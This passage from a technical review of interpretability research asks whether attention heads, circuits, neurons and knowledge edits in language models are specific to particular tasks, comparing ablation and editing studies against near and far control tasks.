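- Task B: the input contains *U* and *W*, and the right output is *aU* + *cW*

The model has to give *U* the same weight *t* in both tasks. The squared error is then *t*² on task A, where *U* is irrelevant, and (*a* − *t*)² on task B. The total is smallest at *t* = *a*/2, which leaves an error of *a*²/4 on each task. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training can concentrate this compromise in particular heads. Removing those heads sets *t* to zero, so the error on task A disappears and the error on task B rises to *a*². A researcher who measured only task A would report a pure improvement. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that the same conflict explains the gains in SmolLM3 or the other language models.

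### From hazardous knowledge to answer letters

WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues found no heads that mattered much for WMDP in particular. Removing the universal head L1H29 lowered scores on WMDP, but also on most other benchmarks. But in the two smaller Llama models, removing a single head lowered scores on all three parts of WMDP to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. The table shows two of these heads, with L1H31 from the larger model for comparison.

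| Head removed | WMDP biology | MMLU | ARC Challenge | HellaSwag | BoolQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, L0H14 | −41.1 | −36.7 | +0.4 | −1.5 | −5.4 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, L0H22 | −30.5 | −21.3 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −1.5 | +1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, L1H31 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −32.8 | −47.8 | −22.3 | −77.2 |

Intervening on L0H14 and L0H22 lowers accuracy to chance on both WMDP and MMLU, but largely preserves it on science questions, reading, common sense and maths. Without MMLU as a control, the two heads would seem specific to hazardous knowledge, but most MMLU questions have nothing to do with weapons or hacking. Bair and colleagues therefore call the heads "knowledge-based multiple choice" heads, and suggest that small models may handle such questions through a mechanism tied to the question format.

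ARC Challenge does not fit this second label. It is also a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but the ablation does not affect it. A floor effect cannot be the reason, since both models start well above chance on ARC and removing other heads does lower their scores. Bair and colleagues' table of these results groups ARC with the tasks that are not knowledge-based multiple choice. But they sorted the tasks partly by whether the ablation affected them, so the grouping cannot explain why ARC was unaffected.

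A likely explanation is the way each benchmark is scored. Bair and colleagues used LMEval (also called the lm-evaluation-harness), a common testing program, but their appendix does not give the scoring rule for each benchmark. In BlackSamorez's *arc_challenge.yaml*, a settings file for this program, the prompt contains the ARC question without options, and the program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. The program's guide, lm-evaluation-harness' *your first task*, includes an example where the program compares the words "no" and "yes" as answers to a question about a passage, as one would expect for BoolQ. WMDP and MMLU prompts usually list the options by letter instead. The prompt in Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, which belongs to another testing program, asks for one of the letters A to D, and prompt code for MMLU on Hugging Face also uses lettered options.

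If Bair and colleagues used settings like these, the best description of L0H14 and L0H22 may be "answer-letter heads", which the model needs to match an answer to its letter. L1H31 gives this reading some support because removing it has the opposite effect, lowering ARC by 33 points and leaving MMLU and WMDP unchanged. A difference in knowledge would not easily explain both patterns. The same contrast is milder in the 1B model, where removing L0H31 lowers ARC by 6 points and GSM8K by 18 but changes MMLU and WMDP by no more than a point.

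Format-matched controls could show whether L0H14 is an answer-letter head. Researchers could give the ARC questions lettered options and score the WMDP questions on the text of the answers. If L0H14 is an answer-letter head, removing it should then lower performance on ARC but not on WMDP. They could also ask lettered questions that need almost no knowledge, such as which of four words is a colour. The result matters to anyone who hopes to make a model safer by deleting the head, because a model that can no longer pick the right letter would fail WMDP but might still explain a dangerous procedure when asked in ordinary words.

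Removing L0H14 also made the 3B model produce about 40% more swear words. The measurement used only 12 prompts, so the increase may be noise, but if it is real, it is another collateral effect. The published table includes this increase in an average of +3.5 over nine benchmarks.

### Other facts, other relations

Near controls have also changed the label of retrieval heads, which help a model find information in a long text. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes how researchers first identified these heads by counting how often a head attends most strongly to the token that the model is copying into its answer. That count can miss heads that find a relevant passage by its meaning, so later studies have used broader measures.

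Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, used such a measure on eight tasks that each involve extracting one kind of fact from the annual reports companies file with the US financial regulator. In three models, they ranked the retrieval heads for each task, ablated the top heads for one task, and measured accuracy on all eight. The other seven tasks serve as near controls, which most studies lack. Within each model, ablating the top heads for one task broadly reduced accuracy on the others too. Someone who had compared a single extraction task only with, say, arithmetic and translation could have named the heads after that one kind of fact.

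Some of the loss after ablation can also be due to the task itself. When Anand and colleagues compared pairs of models, the tasks that collapsed in one model explained 18% to 59% of the variation in which tasks collapsed in the other. Which tasks' heads did the most damage was much less consistent between models, with 2% to 15% of the variation explained. A large drop on a task that collapses easily is therefore weak evidence that the ablated heads are specific to it.

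Ablation studies with far controls have reached conclusions more favourable to task-specificity. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) calls its heads "retrieval-specific" because ablating them severely damages retrieval but hardly affects questions the model answers from memory, such as which country Paris belongs to. The researchers summarise this contrast in a score that equals 1 when retrieval is gone and memory is intact. They highlight the number of ablated heads at which the score is highest, which is the result that best supports their claim. Their result is compatible with that of Anand and colleagues, because retrieval heads can be specific to retrieval, as opposed to recall from memory, without being specific to one kind of retrieved fact.

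A similar revision concerns heads that contribute to a common mistake. After reading "The capital of Italy is Rome", a model becomes more likely to answer "Rome" when asked for the capital of Spain. Niu and colleagues reported in 2025 that ablating certain heads reduces this effect, and that each relation, such as country to capital, has a largely different set of these heads. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) repeated the search for 19 relations in Llama-3.1-8B and tested the heads found for each relation on the others. On the paper's scale, 1 means the ablation undoes all the harm from the distracting sentence, and higher values mean it overshoots.

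Eighty heads chosen for the relation being tested scored 1.40 on average, and eighty chosen on a mixture of all the relations scored 1.46, so searching separately for each relation brought no overall advantage. The searches returned different lists, but heads that appeared on few lists scored only 0.08, so the shared heads accounted for most of the score. Each set was still somewhat specific to its relation. Compared with the average set, it did 0.51 better on its own relation, 0.07 better on related ones, and 0.05 worse on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi conclude that each search finds a mixture of general and relation-sensitive heads.

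### How well the maths heads hold up

The evidence for task-specificity is stronger for the maths heads of Bair and colleagues than for the WMDP heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the heads found with GSM8K also lowered accuracy on Arithmetic, a set of bare sums, by 60 points. Ablating the heads found with Arithmetic lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 37 points and on the general benchmarks by only 0.2. The heads cannot matter only for writing long solutions, because Arithmetic has a different format from GSM8K, and Bair and colleagues list it among the benchmarks they score by comparing the likelihood of given answers. The general benchmarks at least roughly match Arithmetic in format, so if its heads mattered for that format in general, ablating them would probably have lowered accuracy on those benchmarks more.

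Two of the five heads, L16H21 and L15H13, account for 35 of the 41 points lost on GSM8K. Nikankin and colleagues had already identified both in 2024, when they examined how the same model does arithmetic. They found that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum and L15H13 to the second. Jonas and Kording found this kind of evidence missing in their transistor experiment, because it describes what a component does and not just which task fails without it. The heads might also attend to numbers when the model sorts years or copies a phone number. Such tasks would be controls that test the label further, but none of the benchmarks in the study isolates one.

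The support is also weaker in the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B. Intervening on the heads found with GSM8K lowered accuracy on that benchmark from 33% to 10%, but accuracy on Arithmetic only from 52% to 50%, and the published lists of heads for the two datasets do not overlap. For this model, the evidence supports only the label "GSM8K heads".

Other studies have found that some specificity remains with more closely matched controls. *K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) gave Gemma-9B three tasks as yes/no questions: whether a sentence is grammatical, whether an equation is right, and whether a short story about numbers adds up. Each task had a few important heads that the others hardly shared, which the common format cannot explain. Equations and number stories shared more of their consistently important heads than equations and grammar did. However, the study measured whether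 a simple classifier could distinguish right from wrong examples using the model's final activations, not whether the model answered correctly.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, followed the ablation method of Bair and colleagues but used a stricter score. It subtracts the damage to the worst-hit control from the damage to the target, so adding unaffected controls cannot hide damage to one of them. The tasks were also similar to one another: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with factual recall as a more distant control. Across three models, Quirke found a cleanly selective set of five heads in 13 of 18 cases. In two more, ablating the heads damaged the target but also had wider effects, and the other three cases failed. Quirke ranked the heads by this same score, so the choice of heads already depended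 on the controls used to test them. A new set of tasks would be a harder test.

Even a head that passes the control tasks may not do what its label suggests. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating five heads cut the probability of the right answer to about 15% of its former value on clock-time questions, but to no less than about 62% on any control. Quirke then copied the activation of the leading head from a question about adding times into one about subtracting them. This made the answer that addition would give more likely, as expected if the head carries the instruction to add. But that answer became even more likely in a control where both questions asked for the same operation. Quirke concludes that the head carries broad information about the prompt, not the operation itself.

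These results don't show that a model does maths with only five heads. Bair and colleagues report that a model left with little more than its task-specific heads performs poorly. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) fitted an adjustable gate to every head in four Llama models and found that about 53% of heads helped with mathematical reasoning, compared with 26% for syntax and 27% for common sense. Which heads helped also varied between repeated fits, which Nam and colleagues take as a sign that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. A few heads can matter far more for maths than for the control tasks while hundreds of others contribute less to maths. Li and Subramani, who ablated whole circuits, found much less specificity than Bair and colleagues did.

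## Whether the circuits found for different tasks are different circuits

Bair and colleagues searched for the few attention heads that matter most for one task. Li and Subramani instead tested whether the circuits found by standard discovery methods are specific to their tasks. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, then ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks each time. When the circuits were made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, ablating another task's circuit reduced a task's accuracy about as much as ablating its own. When they were made of single neurons, ablating the task's own circuit reduced its accuracy far more.

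### From prompts to circuits

Both discovery methods compare a prompt with an altered version that has a different right answer.

| Task | What the model has to do | What the altered prompt changes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two two-digit numbers | The numbers |
| Boolean Logic | Work out whether "true and (false or true)" is true | One word, which reverses the answer |
| Name task | Complete a sentence with the right one of two names | Which name is the right one |
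| CopyColors | Read which object has which colour, then pick a lettered option | The order of the options |
| ARC Easy | Answer a school science question with lettered options | The order of the options |
| ARC Challenge | Answer a harder science question of the same kind | The order of the options |

A unit gets a high score if its activation differs between the two prompts and the answer is sensitive to that difference. The first method, called EAP-IG, multiplies the two:

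score = (activation on the altered prompt − activation on the original) × average slope

The slope is the rate at which the log-probability of the right answer changes with the unit's activation, averaged over five points between the two prompts. The product estimates the effect of copying that activation from one run into the other. This method computes the estimates for all units at once. The second method, RelP, uses the same product but computes the slope by different rules.

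For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of units. A task's circuit consists of the units that made this list for at least half of the prompts. They then set the circuit's activations to zero and tested the model on 200 new prompts, using two measures:

- Necessity = (accuracy with a random set ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) ÷ accuracy of the intact model
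- Specificity gap = loss on a task when its own circuit is ablated − mean loss on the same task when each of the other five circuits is ablated

They also measured consistency, the share of a single prompt's list that the task's circuit covers. The table gives the median consistency and the means of the other two measures.

| Units and method | Consistency | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
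|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Replacing activations with their averages instead of zero gave similar gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons. The 5.4-point gap for RelP components comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which have gaps of about 13 points. In the other three models, the gap is between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

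The gaps follow the overlap between circuits, which Li and Subramani measure as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. Under EAP-IG, the component circuits for two different tasks have an average overlap of 0.56. Neuron circuits for different tasks hardly overlap, except those for the two ARC tasks. The choice of method affects the component circuit even more than the choice of task, since the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlap by only 0.23. So a component may appear in "the circuit for addition" because of the method used to find that circuit.

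### What a tenth of the components includes

The gap for components may be near zero only because a tenth of the components can make up most of the model. An MLP block counts as one component, just as a single head does. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, and its addition circuit has about 24 MLP blocks and no heads. Any two sets of 24 blocks drawn from 26 share at least 22, so their overlap is at least 0.85 even if the method chose the blocks at random. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks and about as many heads.

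A model that has lost most of its MLP blocks will probably fail at almost any task. If two ablations both reduce performance on a task to its minimum, the specificity gap is zero whatever the ablated parts normally do. The random ablations cannot control for this here, because a matched set needs as many MLP blocks from outside the circuit as the circuit contains. The sizes Li and Subramani report imply that every EAP-IG component circuit in the main comparison contains more than half of its model's MLP blocks, which leaves too few for a matched set. The necessity of 0.56 therefore partly reflects the removal of more MLP blocks than the random ablations remove.

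Smaller circuits are more informative, and the appendix reports several sizes. When the lists contain the top 5% of components, most circuits still show no gap, but this size has a milder form of the same problem. The addition circuit still includes every MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B and about 11 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B. At 1%, a prompt's list contains three components in the Gemma models, seven in the Llama models and twelve in Qwen3-4B, and the addition circuit is specific in most of the models. Li and Subramani do not single out any other task. In one Gemma model, two of the six circuits are empty at this size because no component was on the list for half of the prompts.

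The results for the large circuits could therefore mean either that the tasks share mechanisms or that the model no longer works. The results for the small circuits suggest that addition has some components of its own, but give little evidence that the other five tasks do.

### How the six tasks affect the gap

Two of the six tasks, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, come from the same benchmark and differ mainly in difficulty. Suppose that ablating either ARC circuit lowers performance on ARC Easy by 60 points, and ablating any of the other four lowers it by 20. The five circuits from other tasks then lower it by 28 points on average, so the gap between ARC Easy's own circuit and the others is 32. Without ARC Challenge, the gap would be 40. In general, one perfect duplicate among five comparison circuits reduces the gap by a fifth. That cannot explain a gap as small as 0.7, but it means that the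 neuron results for ARC understate the contrast with unrelated tasks.

CopyColors also resembles the two ARC tasks, because all three ask for the letter of an option. Their altered prompts change only the order of the options, so units that track which letter is right tend to score higher than units that store science facts. Under RelP, the component circuits for CopyColors and the ARC tasks overlap by 0.46 to 0.86, and Li and Subramani point to the shared format as an explanation. Half of the circuits may therefore be partly circuits for answering lettered multiple-choice questions.

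None of the other tasks closely resembles addition. They don't involve subtraction, multiplication, or even copying numerals, so comparing the six tasks can't show whether the addition circuit is specific to addition, to arithmetic or to digits.

It also matters whether we compare effects down a column of the table of effects, which gives the specificity gap, or across a row, which shows collateral damage. These invented losses show how much the two can differ.

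| Circuit ablated | Loss on addition | Loss on trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Addition circuit | 80 | 5 |
| Trivia circuit | 80 | 60 |

The specificity gap is 0 for addition, since ablating either circuit lowers addition performance by 80 points, and 55 for trivia. By this measure, only the trivia circuit is specific. But ablating the addition circuit barely affects trivia, while ablating the trivia circuit harms addition more than it harms trivia. Comparing across the rows gives differences of 75 for the addition circuit and −20 for the trivia circuit, so by this second measure only the addition circuit is specific.

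The direction of the comparison changes the gaps for individual tasks but not their average. The mean of 0 and 55 is 27.5, and so is the mean of 75 and −20. This holds for any table with one circuit per task, because each loss enters both averages with the same weight. The average gap of 0.7 points is therefore the same for the row question, which means that ablating a component circuit reduces performance on its own task by an average of only 0.7 points more than on the other five.

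### Parts that only one task uses

Two circuits can overlap heavily and still each contain distinctive components. To look for these, Li and Subramani split each pair of component circuits into a shared core and two exclusive parts. They ablated each part alone and compared the damage to the target task with the mean damage to the other five. For this experiment they used a stricter definition of a circuit, which includes only the components on the list for every prompt.

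Ablating the shared core did the most harm on every task except addition. Ablating a task's exclusive part harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. For Boolean Logic, the name task and CopyColors, removing the exclusive part hurt the task barely more than removing random components. Li and Subramani suggest that these exclusive components are either noise from the scoring method or parts that contribute to the task but cannot support it alone.

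Addition was again the exception. Ablating the components that were in its circuit but not in the other task's circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. This is strong evidence that addition differs from the other tasks, though losing a quarter of the accuracy on five other tasks would be a serious side effect for anyone who wanted to delete only addition. Some of the difference may come from the MLP blocks. Addition's circuit in Llama-3.2-3B includes all of them, and the other tasks' circuits do not, so the ablated components may include whole blocks that addition needs and the other tasks don't.

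In the same model, all six circuits share 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three heads). One of the heads, L15H18, directs 34% of its attention to the digits in addition prompts, 47% to the names in the name task, and 47% to the words "true" and "false" in Boolean Logic. A researcher who had studied only one of these tasks could have called it a digit head or a name head. Together, the three tasks suggest that it attends to whatever the question is about.

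### Smaller units are more specific and less consistent

Neuron circuits are a much smaller share of the model than component circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, the average neuron circuit contains 2,242 of 239,616 neurons, less than 1%, whereas the component circuits contain most of the MLP blocks and hence most of the neurons. Smaller ablations generally do less damage to other tasks, and the neuron gap shrinks as the circuits grow, from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG when the lists expand from the top 10% to the top 30%. But under EAP-IG, neuron circuits have nearly the same necessity as component circuits, so ablating them does similar harm to their own tasks. Ablation size is therefore not the whole explanation for why they do much less harm to other tasks.

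The gain varies by task. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the neurons in a task's own circuit removed all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of its accuracy on CopyColors and the two ARC tasks. Ablating other tasks' circuits removed 26% to 31% of its accuracy on these four tasks. Boolean Logic and the name task showed no gap between the two kinds of ablation. The model was already guessing on Boolean Logic, so an ablation could hardly lower its accuracy.

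Neuron circuits are more specific to a task than component circuits, but less consistent across prompts. A component circuit includes most of the components that matter for any one prompt, while a neuron circuit includes only about 4% of the neurons that matter. Most of the neurons that matter for one addition problem therefore recur in fewer than half of the others. Li and Subramani conclude that components are too coarse to isolate what is distinctive about a task, and neurons are too fine to describe the task in general.

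They also tried sparse autoencoder features, but only in Gemma 2 2B. These gave a gap of 28.3% of the original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons, and were only slightly more consistent. But the features needed only about a tenth as many units.

A circuit found for a task may partly reflect the wording of the prompts. In the feature circuit for the name task, ablating the 256 features that recur across prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the top features for each prompt cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani infer that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features which select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The same could be partly true of tasks with a large gap. Every addition prompt uses the same wording, which no other task shares, so some of the addition neurons may be specific to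 that wording. Asking the same sums in several ways would show how many are.

### Five heads and whole circuits

Li and Subramani disagree with Bair and colleagues about task-specific components largely because the two studies removed different things. One study removed five attention heads, less than 1% of the 672 in Llama-3.2-3B, and left every MLP block intact. The other removed circuits containing dozens of components, including the MLP blocks that nearly every task uses.

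The studies also chose the parts differently. Bair and colleagues picked heads by how much accuracy a model lost without them, while EAP-IG and RelP pick the units that carry the difference between two similar prompts. Bair and colleagues also excluded the universal heads, whereas a circuit keeps the parts it shares with other circuits. This filtering does not fully explain the studies' different results, because removing the shared core from a circuit is a similar filter, and only addition, of the six tasks, passed the test afterwards.

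The choice of controls also widened the difference between the results, because Bair and colleagues used general benchmarks, which are only distantly related to maths. The same heads would have had a smaller specificity gap if the comparison circuits had included one for a closely related task. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the heads found with GSM8K lowers the GSM8K score by 41 points, and ablating the heads found with the Arithmetic dataset lowers it by 37. With Arithmetic as the only other task, the specificity gap is therefore 4 points, even though ablating either set of heads barely changes scores on the general benchmarks.

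The two studies agree on arithmetic. It provides the best evidence of specificity in the head study, and addition is the only task in the circuit study whose components are specific, both in the smallest circuits and in the exclusive parts. Many tasks can share most of the components they need while a few heads matter mainly for numbers. It is less clear whether other abilities have such heads, because the studies tested different abilities. A direct check would be to ablate the code heads identified by Bair and colleagues and measure performance on Li and Subramani's six tasks.

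### When shared parts are the discovery

Shared components make it harder to delete one ability, but they can make the model easier to understand. If every task had its own circuit, there would be about as many circuits as things the model can do. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, gave an early reason to expect that tasks share components. They compared the name task with one in which GPT-2 Medium reads about three coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them. The two tasks shared 25 of 32 important heads, or 78%.

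In both tasks, some heads detect that a word has occurred twice, others pass this information on, and "mover" heads copy an answer from the text. The repeated name in the name task is the wrong answer, so the signal steers the mover heads away from it. In the colour task, the repeated object directs their attention to the right place in the text. The heads that copy names therefore also copy colours, and the circuit is better described as selecting among options in the text.

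Overlap alone would not justify that label because, as Li and Subramani object, two tasks can share a component either because they use the same method or because every task needs that component. Merullo and colleagues can partly answer this objection, since essentially none of these heads appear in a published circuit for judging which of two years is later, although that circuit comes from the smaller GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues also looked only at attention heads, which excludes the MLP blocks that account for so much of the overlap in the later study. Their best evidence comes from changing how the heads behave. GPT-2 Medium got 49.6% of the colour questions right, partly because the heads that suppress wrong names gave an unclear signal. Adjusting four heads to behave as they did in the name task raised accuracy to 93.7%. There would have been little reason to expect this improvement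 if the shared heads were merely parts that every task needs.

Overlap can also understate what two tasks have in common. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five of the tasks test the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five test its use, such as reasoning or recalling facts. Circuits for form overlapped little with circuits for use, as one would expect if a model had a separate language system, but the circuits for form also hardly overlapped with one another.

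Hanna and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other tasks, with the rest of the model corrupted. The two groups did separate on this measure, which they call cross-task faithfulness. Circuits for form performed other tasks about form better than tasks about use, and the reverse was true of circuits for use. This is compatible with the low overlap because overlap counts every connection equally, and a small shared part may account for most of the performance. Two circuits can also reach the same result by different routes, much as backup heads duplicate the regular ones in the name circuit. The overlap may also be low partly because they built their circuits out of connections between components, and two circuits can use the same heads but connect them differently.

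Researchers have looked for task-specific directions as well as task-specific components. Several defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that a model's safety training occupies its own subspace of the weights, a small set of directions that developers could protect while the rest changes. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*. The directions that most strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour, and harmful and harmless prompts activated overlapping representations. The usefulness control ruled out a safety subspace that a study measuring only safety could have reported. The result concerns linear subspaces, so safety may still be separable in some more complicated way.

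### Whether a neuron has one job

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that few neurons really mix unrelated concepts, contrary to the usual view. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves had one main function and another 7% had two related ones.

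The percentage depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. Cammarata considers these additions natural extensions of one job and accepts that the percentage changes with the threshold for weak activations. A neuron's label has the same weakness as a head's, because it depends on which other inputs researchers check and how large a response counts.

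In the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron tested in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A judge model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text, which is a far control. One of the neurons responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado would lose little accuracy on random passages, since few of them are about tornadoes. Passages chosen to be close to the description would be a harder test. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture what a neuron responds to most, but weaker evidence that the neuron responds to nothing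 else.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Ordinary text may contain few of those. The choice of model matters too. Tigges and colleagues found that their model's predictions became only 2.9% worse when it kept just the strongest 7.8% of certain neuron activations for each token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit to 23 open models and found that the largest Gemma 3 model had to keep 21.5%, and the smallest 37.9%. In that smallest model, *DUNE* (2026) describes one neuron that responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and another that responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose.

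A neuron that represents only one thing may still be used in several tasks. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, could matter for a history question, a film review and a translation. Neuron circuits may be so inconsistent because neurons represent particular content, which means two prompts for the same task use different neurons whenever their content differs.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it says who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron has a single function by this standard, but a developer who switched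 it off to make the model forget the hacking tool could also weaken the model's answer about the Gospel.

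## Which other facts are checked after a knowledge edit

Knowledge editing aims to change only one answer, which would make it more precise than switching off a neuron. Researchers can check only a sample of the other answers. Most have drawn that sample from two datasets, CounterFact and zsRE, as Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* When researchers added other kinds of questions, they found that methods that had looked specific damaged many nearby facts.

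*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an edit that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in New York instead of Paris. Researchers often test editing methods with false facts like this one because a model is unlikely to have learned them in training. If the model answers "New York" afterwards, the edit almost certainly caused it.

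### How an edit changes the weights

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduces ROME, an editing method that treats part of an MLP block as a memory. The key is the block's neuron activations at a token, and multiplying the key by a matrix *W* gives the block's output, called the value. At the last token of "Eiffel Tower", the key identifies the subject and the value carries information about it. ROME and similar methods are called locate-then-edit methods because they first locate the layer and token where a change most influences the answer.

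The edit itself has two steps. The editor searches for a value *m* that makes the model answer "New York" when it replaces the block's normal output at that token. Then the editor looks for a change Δ to the matrix that produces this value without disturbing others. Liu and colleagues give the objective that many of these methods share, including ROME's successor MEMIT:

minimise  Σ ‖(*W* + Δ)*kᵢ* − *mᵢ*‖² + λ × Σ ‖Δ*kⱼ*‖²

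The first sum runs over the facts to edit and measures how far the block's new output is from the desired value. The second runs over a sample of other keys, usually from Wikipedia text, and measures how much the edit changes the output for each. λ weights this preservation term.

For a single edit, ROME requires an exact fit to the new value, and the solution shows where side effects should occur. Write *k*\* for the key of the Eiffel Tower, and *C* for a matrix that records how keys vary together in the Wikipedia sample. For any other key *k*, the edit changes the block's output by

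(*m* − *Wk*\*) × *s*(*k*), where *s*(*k*) = (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) ÷ (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

The first factor is the full change that turns Paris into New York. The second is 1 for the Eiffel Tower's key and close to 0 for keys very unlike it. A subject with a similar key, perhaps the Louvre, receives part of the change.

Other facts about the Eiffel Tower are at greater risk of changing. A token's key depends only on that token and the ones before it, so "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by" have the same key at "Tower". The edited block therefore adds the same information in both cases, and later layers have to filter it out when the prompt is about the designer. ROME's one safeguard against this is a penalty, applied while searching for *m*, on changes in how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a".

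### From unrelated facts to neighbouring ones

In zsRE, a dataset of questions and answers, the control for each edit is a single unrelated fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which introduced ROME, calls this a poor test of damage, because the fact is drawn from a huge range and an edit is more likely to affect similar subjects. The paper instead uses CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts with controls closer to each edit. These controls include neighbourhood prompts, which ask for the same relation as the edit but for another subject with the same original answer. For an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location, one such prompt is "The Louvre is located in", because the Louvre is also in Paris. The neighbourhood score is the share of these prompts for which the model still gives the original answer a higher probability than the new one.

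ROME and ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact had similar results on the zsRE controls but very different results on the CounterFact controls, which are closer to the edited fact. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of the zsRE control questions correctly before any edit, 24.2% after ROME and 23.2% after fine-tuning. Its neighbourhood score on CounterFact was 78.1% before editing, 75.4% after ROME and 40.4% after fine-tuning. The edits in CounterFact are also harder, so the controls may not account for the whole difference.

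ROME's good result did not hold under the next set of controls. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, placed the edited sentence before each neighbourhood prompt and called the modified benchmark CounterFact+. In the running example, the model would read that the Eiffel Tower is in New York and then have to say where the Louvre is. The table gives the neighbourhood scores for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

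| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% | 20 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer, with a limit on the change | 79% | 54% | 25 |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% | 42 |
| ROME | 79% | 33% | 46 |

The extra sentence also lowers the unedited model's score by 20 points, so only the drop beyond that is attributable to editing. That leaves 26 points for ROME, 22 for MEMIT and 5 for limited fine-tuning, which moves from joint last of the three methods to first. But limited fine-tuning also edits less thoroughly. In the original CounterFact tests on GPT-J, its edits carried over to reworded prompts in only 48% of cases, compared with 99% for ROME. A weaker edit has less effect that could spread to other facts, so a fair comparison of specificity needs edits of similar strength.

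Wang, Tang and colleagues added questions about other properties of the edited subject, such as the colour of the Eiffel Tower. They edited GPT-J one fact at a time, using 1,683 factual statements. Each score is again the share of prompts for which the model ranks the true answer above the edited one. PMET is another method derived from ROME.

| Control | Example | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | PMET |
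|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another subject | The Louvre is located in | 82% | 79% | 83% | 81% |
| Another subject, after the edited sentence | The Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre is located in | 62% | 30% | 31% | 40% |
| Another property of the same subject | The colour of the Eiffel Tower is | 80% | 12% | 17% | 28% |

All three methods look specific in the first row, but in the other two rows the edited model wrongly produced the edited answer in more than half of the cases. After a ROME edit, for example, a model could say that the colour of the Eiffel Tower is New York. On such questions about another property, the model assigned an average probability of 48.4% to the edited answer and 3.3% to the true one.

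The shared key makes this failure likely, and Wang, Tang and colleagues traced it to the later layers. In the edited model, some attention heads attend too strongly to the edited subject and carry "New York" to the end of the sentence, whatever the question. Copying the unedited model's attention weights into ten consecutive layers reduced the probability of the edited answer by 54% on one of two tests and 90% on the other. Penalizing such shifts in attention during editing also helped, and edit success fell by only 0.19%.

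An edit that is too strong in one context can also be too weak in another. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) put a sentence related to the old answer before the edited prompt. Edit success with MEMIT fell from about 91% to 69%, because the model often went back to the old fact.

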